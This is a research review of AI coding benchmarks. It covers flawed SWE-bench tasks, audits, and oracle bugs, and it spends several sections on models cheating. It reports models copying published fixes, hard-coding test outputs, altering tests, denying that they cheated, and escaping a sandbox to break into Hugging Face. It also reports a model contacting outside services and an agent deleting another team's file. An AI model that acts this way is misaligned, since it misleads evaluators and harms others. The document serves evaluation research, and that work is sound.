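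Contamination also makes narrow tests more harmful, because scores on those tasks then partly measure memorization. A model trained on the pyreverse fix can reproduce the function name the tests require, while an equally capable model that wasn't trained on it may fail.

### What a score of 97% means

Scores have risen greatly since the audit. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5 ranked first on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, passing 485 tasks (97.0%). It failed 15, so it must have passed at least 67 of the roughly 82 tasks that OpenAI had found faulty.

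The model may have guessed conventional names, done more than the issue asked, or remembered the fixes. Models have also looked up answers during other tests. Some of the faults may have been less serious than the auditors thought. The score alone doesn't show which of these explanations apply.

A 97% score also doesn't show that the model could resolve 97% of the issues in an unfamiliar project. The tasks come from well-known Python projects, and 455 of the 500 take an hour or less, according to Vals AI's breakdown. Passing the tests is also a lower standard than maintainers apply, since METR's reviewers would have rejected about half of the passing patches they saw.

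The benchmark no longer separates the best models, either. The top three on the Vals AI leaderboard are four tasks apart, and Vals AI has stopped testing new models on it. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) compared 29 pairs of leading entries on SWE-bench's own leaderboard and found no reliable difference within any pair.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

In February, OpenAI advised evaluators to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public. To make the tasks fairer, people listed the requirements for each one and checked whether the tests were relevant and reliable. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

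In July, OpenAI audited the public tasks and withdrew its recommendation. An automatic filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task in its repository, where they could run tests and check whether the surrounding code resolved an apparent ambiguity. A researcher made the final decision. In parallel, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed an opinion before reading the filter's analysis.

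The agents' review found 200 broken tasks (27% of the benchmark) and the engineers' review found 249 (34%), so OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the estimate leaves out any faults the filter missed.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four categories:

- The tests insist on details of the implementation.
- The instructions leave out requirements that the tests enforce.
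- The instructions are misleading or contradict the tests.
- The tests check too little, so incomplete solutions can pass.

The engineers agreed with the agents' choice of category in 74% of cases. They disagreed most about tests that check too little, which the engineers gave as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. These faults may be harder to spot because reviewers have to notice that a test is missing.

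*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had warned against the switch the day after OpenAI recommended it. Its author used Claude to audit 100 randomly chosen tasks and found many lenient tests. One task requires that users be able to register without an email address, but its tests always supply one.

The post also describes a task whose tests require a wrong answer. A bug in the program flipt made the condition "is not one of" behave like "is one of". The developers later corrected it, but the benchmark uses the older tests. One of them checks whether 3 "is not one of" the numbers 5, 3.14159 and 4, and passes only if the answer is "false", so a correct program fails.

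### The makers' repair

The benchmark's makers published a revised version in October 2026, described in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026). They report repairing 391 of the 731 public tasks and discarding 89, leaving 642. In the last round of audits, AI agents and a human auditor flagged 200 tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking them. The engineers rejected the complaints about 45 of the tasks, so an agent's report of a fault needs checking too.

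If a hidden test checked a behaviour that the developers' fix added, the engineers made sure the instructions stated that behaviour, but not how the developers implemented it. In one task, the instructions were to use a folder's name as the name of an app, which gives "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". The engineers added an instruction to remove the ".app" ending. When the tests were at fault, the team usually discarded the task.

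After each repair to the instructions, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or the developers' fix wrote a solution from the new text alone. The team kept the repair only if this solution passed the hidden tests. This checks directly for false rejections, although a different correct solution could still fail.

Claude Opus 5 solved 638 of the 642 revised tasks (99.4%) without internet access. Unless it relied on memory, almost none of these tasks can be impossible. But the score doesn't measure false acceptances, since a wrong patch that passes the tests counts as a success. Dan and colleagues discarded 33 tasks because their tests were insufficient, and added a check to the tests of only one.

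### Why audits report different numbers

Researchers who audited or filtered the same 731 tasks counted very different numbers of bad tasks, mainly because their standards differed. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) needed high-quality tests for a study of test writing, so it scored each task's tests from 0 to 100 and excluded tasks scoring below 80. *One to More, More to One* (2026) excluded only tasks for which an auditor had published specific evidence.

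| Source | Tasks excluded or found faulty | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| *One to More, More to One* | 113 (15%) | Published evidence about the individual task |
| OpenAI, agents' review | 200 (27%) | Broken, in the judgement of agents and a researcher |
| OpenAI, engineers' review | 249 (34%) | Broken, in the judgement of engineers |
| *SWEPatchTest* | 270 (37%) | Test quality below 80 out of 100 |
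| Dan and colleagues | 480 (66%) | Any task-specific repair, or removal |

The highest figure includes 247 tasks whose main problem was in the grading software or environment. Some scripts ran all of a project's tests when only a few were relevant, which could exhaust the machine's memory. Another 21 tasks had miscellaneous changes. The other 212 tasks (29%) had faults in the instructions or tests. This is close to OpenAI's estimate, though the two audits may not have picked the same tasks.

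Audits can rely less on opinion if they require a demonstration of each fault. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (2026) does this for 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym. When a model flags a test as too strict, an agent writes an alternative fix that follows the task description but differs from the developers' fix in the suspect detail. The audit counts a fault only if the tests reject the alternative. A model still has to judge whether the alternative is reasonable, but anyone can run it and see that it fails. Only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed the study's checks.

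### Planting faults in an oracle

The software that runs a benchmark can produce wrong verdicts even if the tasks and tests are sound. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Junjie Chen, 2026) stud
ies this in τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent serves the customers of a simulated shop or airline, with a language model playing the customer. The oracle carries out a reference solution and compares the resulting database with the one the agent left. It also checks whether the agent's replies contain the required information.

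Chen wrote eight checks for an oracle of this kind. For example, an agent that does nothing must fail, the reference solution must pass, and scoring the same session twice must give the same verdict. Chen then planted seven kinds of fault, such as accepting every session or ignoring the database, to test whether the checks would detect them. Chen tried several versions of each kind in the shop, the airline and a purpose-built test setting.

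In 57 combinations of fault and setting, the faulty oracle's behavior differed measurably from that of a correct one. The checks caught 54 of these and raised no false alarm on the correct oracle. All three misses came from one fault, which made the oracle hide its own crashes, so the check for crashes recorded that it didn't apply. Chen designed all the faults, and the checks may do worse on faults that nobody has thought of.

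One of the planted faults was a copy of a real one. τ-bench's oracle works out the expected result by resetting the database and running the reference solution, but it doesn't then restore the database to the state the agent left it in. Its first verdict is correct, so τ-bench's own scores are unaffected. But Chen's software scored each session separately after it had ended, when the database already held the reference solution's result. The oracle was then comparing that result with itself, so even an agent that only said goodbye passed the database comparison.

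Chen corrected the scores by replaying the recorded actions from 4,320 sessions on a clean database. The success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first place to third, and Qwen3.7-Plus replaced it, although its lead over the second model could be due to chance. An auditor who read only the tasks would have missed this fault, because it arose from the way two pieces of software shared a database.

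Chen tried to apply the checks to a second benchmark but could not, because an outside program can't reconstruct the reference result from that benchmark's records. An evaluator who wants this kind of audit therefore has to design the oracle to allow it.

### Should tests stay secret?

Contamination is the main argument for keeping benchmarks secret, and OpenAI recommends investing in privately written ones for this reason. Scale Labs took its public tasks from projects whose licences might discourage companies from training on the code. OpenAI still found some contamination in those tasks, though it was rarer and milder than in SWE-bench Verified.

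Private tasks can also show whether public scores are too high. Scale AI has 276 tasks from the private code of 18 startups. GPT-5 solved 14.9% of these, compared with 23.1% of the public tasks. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports a much larger gap on tasks that use code licensed from companies. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38.8% of these tasks, compared with 99.1% of the revised SWE-bench Pro.

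But outsiders can't tell what causes these gaps. The private tasks may be harder, or their tests may reject correct solutions. Real-SWE has only ten tasks, so impossible tests in three of them would limit every model to 70%. Tests can be wrong even after people check them, as happened in both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Outsiders could find faults such as flipt's reversed condition because the tests were public. If the tests had been secret, readers would have blamed the model when a correct program failed.

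In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include audit results, the unstated requirements that tests enforce, contamination checks, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. Ganhotra would also apply the rule to companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)" without disclosing what the benchmark contained or how it was vetted.

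Ganhotra also criticises OpenAI for publishing the findings of its two audits but not its verdict on each task. OpenAI did release the reviewers' annotations in 2024, with *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*. Without the verdicts, *One to More, More to One* could exclude only one task on the evidence of OpenAI's SWE-bench Pro audit, although OpenAI had found at least 200 broken ones.

An evaluator can keep an audit trail without publishing the tests. Disclosing an unstated requirement reveals something about the tests, but a requirement that every accepted program must meet belongs in the task description anyway. If stating the requirement would reveal the solution, that suggests the test is too narrow, and the evaluator should replace it or drop the task.

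One compromise is to publish some tasks and keep the rest secret, as SWE-bench Pro does. It withholds 858 tasks from open-source projects, along with its tasks from startups. If the same process produced all the tasks, an audit of the public ones is evidence about the secret ones. By that reasoning, Scale AI should expect many faults in its unpublished tasks until it audits them.

Evaluators can also keep replacing their tasks with recent ones. Ganhotra cites LiveCodeBench as an example. Evaluators who do this can publish the old tests without affecting the scores of models already trained, but outsiders find any errors only after people have used the scores.

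Rescoring models on only the sound tasks shows how much the faulty ones affect the results. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) recalculated the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard twice, once without the tasks that had major faults and once without any flagged tasks. An evaluator could publish such scores for a secret benchmark, along with the number of tasks removed and the reasons, but readers would still have to trust the evaluator's audit.

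## Observed behaviour: models that obtain the answer instead of solving the task

A model can pass fair tests on a sound task without solving it. SWE-bench, for example, consists of bugs that developers have already fixed, and their fixes are on the public web. If a model finds one of these fixes and submits it, the oracle correctly accepts it, because the fix does repair the bug. But the oracle doesn't check where the code came from, and the evaluator will read the score as evidence that the model can repair bugs nobody has fixed yet.

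A model may also remember a fix from its training data, which often leaves no trace. If it instead obtains the answer during the test, its actions appear in the transcript, which records its messages, its commands and their results. Researchers who study transcripts call obtaining the answer this way cheating or reward hacking, terms they also use for other shortcuts.

### Copied answers, fitted code and altered grading

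Hidden tests don't catch a copied answer, because the copied code works. They are more useful against code that fits only the visible tests. For example, a program that stores the expected outputs of those tests will fail on other inputs, unless the model that wrote it has learned about the hidden tests from earlier verdicts.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) detects code fitted to the tests by changing the tests to contradict the written specification, so any program that passes must have violated the specification. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents problems from LiveCodeBench and easy opportunities to hard-code the expected outputs or edit the test files. A language model judge detected the clear cases well, and hidden tests improved detection only slightly. Agents cheated much more often on nine ambiguous problems, whose tests required something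 the problem statement didn't. An honest program will probably fail such tests, so fitting the code to them may be the only way to pass.

A model interferes with the grading if it changes the tests, the grading program or the recorded result. The verdict then no longer depends on whether the code works.

### Copied fixes in SWE-bench Pro

In June 2026 Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, published Jain's study of copied answers, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. The study used a model to audit 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 working on SWE-bench Pro. The auditing model was given each task and transcript but not whether the attempt had passed. It classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved the known fix, usually from the public web and sometimes from later versions of the project left in the sandbox.

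Cursor then closed both sources and ran the benchmark again, and Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The model had solved about 637 tasks in the first run, about 401 of them (63%) with a retrieved fix, and it solved only about 103 fewer in the second. If its results on the other tasks stayed the same, it solved nearly 300 of those 401 without the published answer.

The lower score is also an imperfect measure of ability. When passing the tests depends on details of the developers' own solution, as OpenAI found in some SWE-bench Pro tasks, a copied fix passes while an equally correct independent one may fail. Some of the 14-point drop may therefore come from tests rejecting correct solutions once the model could no longer copy the fix. Closing the network can also cut off documentation that a programmer would normally consult. Jain does not report comparing the auditor with human reviewers,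 and notes that the rates depend on the prompt, with more attempts when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping.

Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, lost more than Opus 4.8, falling from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point, and Jain concludes that newer models cheat far more. But ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026) reports that a review by the data company Datacurve found that about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes on the same benchmark, and 18% of Opus 4.7's, copied the fix from the project's history. The set-ups may have differed. Both results could also be right if Opus 4.6 mostly copied fixes for bugs it could have repaired anyway, so a small drop in score doesn't prove that a model rarely copies.

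### Telling models not to cheat

In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode tested whether instructions help prevent this behaviour. They gave 22 models 23 challenges from the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench. In each challenge, the model has to exploit a weakness in a practice system to obtain a secret string, and the oracle checks only the string. Every model attempted every challenge once under each of three sets of instructions.

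| Instructions | Runs with an attempt to cheat | Passes that involved cheating | Challenges solved without cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of cheating | 33.0% | 78 of 210 (37.1%) | 26.1% |
| Solve the challenge legitimately | 18.6% | 30 of 204 (14.7%) | 36.0% |
| List of forbidden actions, with automatic failure | 8.5% | 11 of 185 (5.9%) | 34.4% |

The instructions did not reduce the number of honest solutions, but eight models still passed by cheating at least once under the strictest version. In seven runs with that version, the model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

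"Cheating" is a strong word for the first row, because 161 of the 167 cases involved a web search, which nobody had forbidden. Kouremetis and colleagues counted searches for the challenge's solution but not searches for general techniques. They also counted a pass as cheated whenever the transcript contained an attempt to cheat, even if the model might have passed without it. The 37.1% is therefore the share of passes that are doubtful as evidence of skill, and the share that depended on cheating could be lower.

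Results for single models are uncertain because each model attempted each challenge only once under each set of instructions. The researchers estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four of the 23 challenges by chance. Kouremetis's blog post on the study (2026) says that instructions increased cheating in four models, but the paper attributes the increases it discusses to chance. Some changes are too large to be explained by chance. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 attempted to cheat on 65.2% of the challenges without instructions and on none with the strictest instructions.

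### Searching when there is nothing to find

Models look for the answer even when there is none to find. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave nine models 20 tasks from three large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. The sandbox had no network connection and contained no later version of the project, so there was no answer to copy, but nearly every model searched for one. The models typically began by trying to solve the task and started searching when they got stuck, first in the project's history and then in the rest of the sandbox.

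Gui ran each model three times per task and used the variation in results as a sign of difficulty. In general, more models tried to obtain the answer on harder tasks. Only two tasks had no such attempts, and both were easy: correcting a malformed email address in a copyright notice and adding a missing file-type label.

Gui reports no rates. The tables mark a type of search if it occurred in any of the three runs, so they don't show whether it occurred once or in every run. Some of the searches have legitimate uses, and Gui excuses one type on a task about a faulty build system, where looking at installed software is part of the job. Gui did not test GPT models. Gui attributes the behaviour to training in environments that leaked answers, which is plausible, but did not compare models trained with and without such leaks.

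Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception, with no attempts apart from the excused type. Gui infers that recent Claude models no longer have the problem, but a difference in set-up is a more likely explanation than a change in the model. The same model retrieved most of its fixes in Cursor's study and had the highest rate of attempts in Dreadnode's test without instructions, and it had a working web connection in both.

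### Why the rates differ so much

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, ranks 20 models by the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, and shows large differences between them. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

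All the models face the same scenarios, so differences this large probably reflect the models themselves. But Gray Swan defines cheating broadly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a 9,100 MB file another team was still using. Deleting the file was a serious fault, but it gave the agent no test answers, so the tracker's rates don't measure how much cheating inflates a benchmark score. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private to keep them out of training data, which also prevents outsiders from checking whether each counted action was really cheating.

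The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. A Chinese report, 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, gives the rates. They look low beside some of the others, but the studies measured different things:

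| Source | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Jain | Passes with a retrieved fix, one model | 63% |
| ProPakistani | Passes with a fix copied from the project's history, two models | 18% and 25% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | Runs with an attempt to cheat, no instructions, 22 models | 0% to 65.2% |
| 茄子 | Runs with an attempt to cheat, five models | 7.8% to 14.1% |
| Gray Swan | Runs with cheating of any kind, 20 models | 0.8% to 62.8% |

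Even on one kind of task, how often a model tries to cheat depends on the rules it is given. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of the Institute's runs, which had explicit limits. In Dreadnode's tests, it did so in 56.5% of runs without instructions and 8.7% of runs with the strictest instructions. The rate also depends on the task. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at early tasks from the MirrorCode benchmark. The same model did so in 30.4% of Dreadnode's runs without instructions.

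Agents also imitate one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing any teammate's work, compared with 94% of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat. Most agents copied even a cheat labelled as rejected, so an evaluator who lets agents share their work should reject cheats and also remove them from the shared record.

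### Incidents

Case reports show what models can do, but not how often they do it. BrowseComp is an OpenAI benchmark that tests whether models can find obscure facts on the web. MIRI recounts that in March 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, located the answers online and decoded them. The model was clearly trying to get the test answers, because it decoded them instead of researching the question. This behaviour is hard to prevent, because a test of web research needs web access and encoding the published answers was not enough to protect them.

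A more damaging incident occurred in July 2026, when a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. InternetUA reports that the agents were trying to find the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. If so, the break-in was an extreme version of the searches in Dreadnode's study, with a real company as the target. This account of the agents' aim is second-hand, however, and the best evidence would be their transcripts, which record what they looked for before and after they got in. OpenAI has published an account of the incident, and METR and the research group Redwood have published an independent assessment. *What I learned from cheating clankers* (Wilson, 2026) lists both among the sources for a podcast on benchmark cheating.

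茄子 describes a milder case from the UK tests, in which a set-up error made one task impossible. The model kept looking for a way to finish and eventually ran code that contacted services outside the Institute's systems and set off a security alert. The Institute found no damage. Evaluators can reduce this risk by first confirming that each task has a solution, as Amazon's service does with its reference patches.

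### Closing the sources and separating the grading

Blocking network access and removing later versions of the project is the most direct way to stop models from copying answers. Cursor's set-up deletes the project's history before the model starts and restores it for grading. It also blocks all network traffic except downloads from approved software libraries. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed later history from their images.

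*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that allowed other shortcuts, such as skipping required checks or tampering with functions used for grading. Kouremetis and colleagues cite its finding that a better-protected environment reduced such exploits by 87.7%.

Amazon's researchers found that some correct patches fail in a closed environment. A closed test also doesn't measure how well a model uses the web, as programmers do in ordinary work. For this reason, Jain prefers tasks from private code, where the model can have web access without finding the fix.

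Grading in a separate sandbox protects the oracle from programs and settings the model left behind. It doesn't prevent the model from copying answers, and it doesn't block all interference. Kouremetis and colleagues mention a demonstration at the University of California, Berkeley, in which an agent scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified by making every test report success. If the submitted patch contains the code that does this, that code will enter the clean sandbox too. The oracle therefore also has to restore the original test files and record the result somewhere the submitted code can't reach.

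### Reading the transcripts

Transcript review can find cheating that the environment failed to prevent. NIST, the US standards institute, used a model-based tool to search old transcripts and had people confirm each case of successful cheating, but warned that the tool may have missed others. In 2025 NIST urged other evaluators to adopt such tools and share what they find. The UK Institute has people check transcripts before it publishes capability results. Its researchers also asked models whether they had cheated and read the models' written reasoning, but both methods missed cases.

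Dreadnode checked transcripts in four stages. A model read each transcript, and a simple program searched it for suspicious phrases and commands. The model then reviewed any case where the two results differed, and a person decided any cases still unresolved. Kouremetis and colleagues added the later stages after reading several hundred transcripts themselves, because the model missed attempts in transcripts of more than 100 messages. They did not independently test the model's accuracy before the study.

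The average transcript had 111 messages, and the average run used 3.7 million tokens. Many of those tokens are probably repeated, since an agent normally receives its whole history again at each step. Even at ten minutes per transcript, a person would need 253 hours to read the study's 1,518 transcripts. At the same rate, the 211,625 attempts in which Amazon's researchers counted distinct patches would take about 35,000 hours, or some 20 years of full-time work.

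Automatic screening reduces the work but still leaves a lot to read. Suppose 1% of 100,000 accepted runs involved cheating, and a screening model flags 95% of those and 5% of the honest ones. It flags 950 cheated runs and 4,950 honest ones, and misses 50 cheated runs. At ten minutes per run, a person would need almost 1,000 hours to read the flagged ones. An evaluator who only wants to know whether cheating is common can read a random sample instead. Reading 300 accepted runs takes 50 hours, and if careful readers find no cheating in them, the rate is probably below 1%.

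### Scores with and without suspect runs

Once reviewers have identified the suspect runs, the evaluator has to decide how to score them. Kouremetis and colleagues recommend publishing two figures: the pass rate, which includes cheated passes, and the solve rate, which counts them as failures. They report that Anthropic instead excludes cheated attempts from its software-engineering scores for Claude Opus 4.7. The choice can change the score completely, as Opus 4.8's results in the Dreadnode study show:

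| Treatment of the suspect runs | Challenges solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count cheated passes as passes | 19 of 23 | 83% |
| Count cheated passes as failures | 8 of 23 | 35% |
| Leave out every run with an attempt to cheat | 8 of 8 | 100% |
| New run, told to solve the challenges legitimately | 20 of 23 | 87% |
| New run, strictest instructions | 14 of 23 | 61% |

Leaving out the suspect runs gives a perfect score because every run without an attempt to cheat succeeded. If models look for answers mainly when they are stuck, as Gui observed, the remaining runs are the easy ones. Counting cheated passes as failures makes the score too low, since the model solved most of the challenges honestly when told to. One new run isn't enough to determine the score, because the two new runs differ by six challenges, more than the four the researchers would expect from chance. An evaluator can publish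 the first two figures with the number of suspect runs, then repeat those tasks several times with the sources closed.

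## Prototypes: private tests with scores that others can check

When the tests are secret, readers have to take the published scores on trust. The test owner won't share the tests because someone could train a model on them, and the model owner won't share the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) because they are expensive to produce and easy to copy. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that either the evaluator used to have to risk handing over the prompts or the company had to risk handing over the model.

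### How each party could cheat

The test owner could invent a score, give one company the tests in advance, or set easier tests for one model than for another.

If an evaluator tests a model over the internet, the model's owner sees every prompt and could train on it. Evaluators can expose test items this way by accident. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that researchers exposed 4.7 million test items from 263 benchmarks to OpenAI's models by testing them.

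The model owner could also answer with a different model from the one it sells. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, Pal, Zahran and colleagues consider hosts that secretly substitute a cheaper model, but during a test the owner is tempted to substitute a better one. Evaluators can get the wrong model even without deceit. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Fable 5 refused some test prompts or passed them to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and its fallback rate on ProgramBench was 100%.

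A third party that runs the tests on its own machines could copy both the tests and the weights, or run a different program and make up the result.

TRUCE, a platform for private benchmarks, supports five arrangements. Three of them each rely on one party to be honest: the model owner, the test owner (who can run the model if its weights are public), or a third party that receives both the model and the test. Of the other two, one uses trusted hardware and the other uses encrypted computation.

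### Trusted hardware

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how outsiders can check what runs inside. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. As each layer of software loads, the enclave records that layer's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip then signs the list of hashes to produce a report called an attestation.

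Before sending any data, a user gives the enclave a new random number, which the report must include so that nobody can reuse an old report. The user then compares the hashes in the report with the expected ones. If the source code is public and always compiles to the same file, anyone can compute the expected hashes.

Applied to a code benchmark, Trask and colleagues' procedure would run as follows:

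1. One party rents an enclave and starts it with the agreed software. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
2. Both parties request an attestation and check it.
3. The model owner sends the encrypted weights, and the test owner sends the encrypted problems and hidden tests. Each also sends the code needed to use them.
4. Each party reviews the other's code. Nothing runs until both approve.
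5. The enclave runs the model, tests the programs it writes, releases the score and shuts down.

Either party may also want to hide part of its code. The enclave then checks that the hidden part uses only functions from an agreed list, such as adding arrays of numbers, none of which can send data out. In step 5, the model's programs would still need a sandbox inside the enclave, or one could leak the hidden tests along with the results.

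OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a 2024 rehearsal by Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute, which used only public material (the old model GPT-2 and part of a biology dataset). The 2026 pilot used private material from both sides. The research institute AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on safety prompts that no model had ever processed, and Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own prompts. Neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at less than 5%, citing a 2023 NVIDIA article.

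The pilot fell short of the full procedure in three ways. Gemini's software used proprietary functions, so AVERI could not inspect all of it or check it against an agreed list. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its hash. Google's own service both signed and verified the attestation. AVERI knew about the proprietary functions and accepted the arrangement.

The third shortfall is the most serious. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't conspire against them. In the pilot, Google ran the cloud and owned the model, so AVERI had to rely partly on the company it was hiding the prompts from. This is still much safer than sending Google the prompts in readable form, but a test on another company's cloud, with independent verification, would be more convincing.

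AVERI's staff also graded the responses themselves, so the public has to trust their judgement. A code benchmark can avoid this by running the oracle inside the enclave. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes "attestable audits" of this kind, in which outsiders can verify that a particular model was run on a particular test and that nobody altered the result. The enclave can include a hash of the weights in its report, but the company would also have to serve customers from attested machines to show that they get the same model.

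An enclave also can't stop repeated scores from revealing information about the tests, so the test owner still needs to cap submissions or use a method like the Ladder.

### Computing on encrypted data

Secure multi-party computation lets two parties calculate a result from their combined data without either party showing its data to the other or to anyone else. It doesn't need a special chip. The simplest version splits every number into two random-looking shares.

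Suppose the model contains the number 7, the test contains the number 3, and all arithmetic keeps only the last two digits. The model owner splits 7 into 52 and 55, which add up to 107, or 07. The test owner splits 3 into 91 and 12. One machine receives 52 and 91, the other receives 55 and 12, and neither pair reveals the original numbers. To add the numbers, each machine adds its own shares, which gives 43 and 67. These add up to 110, or 10, which is the right answer.

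To multiply, the machines have to exchange messages. They first obtain shares of two random numbers, say 20 and 35, and of their product, 700, or 00. They then reveal the differences 7 − 20 and 3 − 35, which are 87 and 68 in two-digit arithmetic and look random to both. The product they want is

*(87 + 20) × (68 + 35) = 87×68 + 87×35 + 20×68 + 20×35,*

and each machine can compute its share of the right-hand side. The four terms end in 16, 45, 60 and 00, and their sum ends in 21, which is 7 × 3.

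In an evaluation, the model owner shares out the weights and the test owner shares out the test items. The two machines run the whole model on the shares and combine them only at the end, to reveal whether the answer was correct. A language model performs billions of multiplications for each word, so the messages add up. Rajore and colleagues compared an ordinary machine with trusted hardware and with EzPC, a more refined system for computing on encrypted data:

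| Model | Extra time, trusted hardware | Slowdown, EzPC | Data exchanged per item, EzPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base (text) | 18% | 965 times | 0.8 GB |
| Airavata (Hindi text) | 1.6% | 1,461 times | 15 GB |
| Llama 2 7B (text) | 1.1% | 232 times | 39 GB |
| VGG16 (images) | 5% | 598 times | 0.3 GB |

Llama's test had 5,153 items. At the measured speeds, an ordinary machine or an enclave would finish it in under five minutes, while EzPC would need 17.6 hours and exchange 199 TB of data. For each item, the model has to predict only the last word of a passage. If every token took EzPC the same 12 seconds, a 1,000-token program would take over three hours, though a model can save time by reusing earlier work. These figures are from 2024, and Rajore and colleagues note that the amount of data exchanged has been falling each year.

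EzPC also doesn't prevent some kinds of cheating. It assumes that both sides follow the agreed protocol and know the model's architecture. It keeps the inputs private but doesn't check where they came from, so a model owner could enter the weights of a different model.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the evidence. The most common type in this field, the zk-SNARK, is short, and a reader can check it without exchanging messages with the prover.

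The prover first writes the statement as a list of equations, which cryptographers call a circuit. Take the logical formula "(x or y) and (not-x or z)", and write 1 for true and 0 for false. Values for x, y and z satisfy the formula if

*(1 − x)(1 − y) = 0 and x(1 − z) = 0,*

with further equations such as x(1 − x) = 0 to ensure that each value is 0 or 1. One solution is x = 1, y = 0 and z = 1.

The prover then combines all the equations into a single claim that two polynomials are equal. If any equation fails, the polynomials differ and can agree at only a few points. Checking one random point therefore almost always exposes a false claim, much as Freivalds' test exposes a wrong matrix product. Encryption and added random terms keep the solution hidden.

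Such a proof takes little time to check. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026), which applies the method to a different problem, gives a proof size of 256 bytes and a checking time of about 8 milliseconds for Groth16, a common type. However, Groth16 needs a new setup for every circuit. The setup chooses the secret random point, and anyone who kept a copy of it could forge proofs. Another type, PLONK, uses one setup for all circuits but takes about 25 milliseconds to check.

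*P4Bench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues) uses zk-SNARKs to evaluate language models. Its problems are public, but the answers are kept secret. The model solves a problem, its provider turns the answer into a proof, and anyone can verify the proof without learning the answer, so later models can't pick up the answers from published results. For some problems, the model must find values that satisfy a logical formula, like the one above but much larger. For others, it must find a discrete logarithm, such as the exponent x for which 3ˣ leaves remainder 6 when divided by 7. Here x is 3, since 3³ = 27. With large numbers, the exponent is hard to find but quick to check.

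Zhao and colleagues report that the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones and that making and checking the proofs is practical. But the proofs show only that the provider knows a correct answer, which it could have found with ordinary software for solving logical formulas instead of the model. The public still has to trust the provider's claim that the answers came from the model, although it no longer has to trust the benchmark's organiser to check them.

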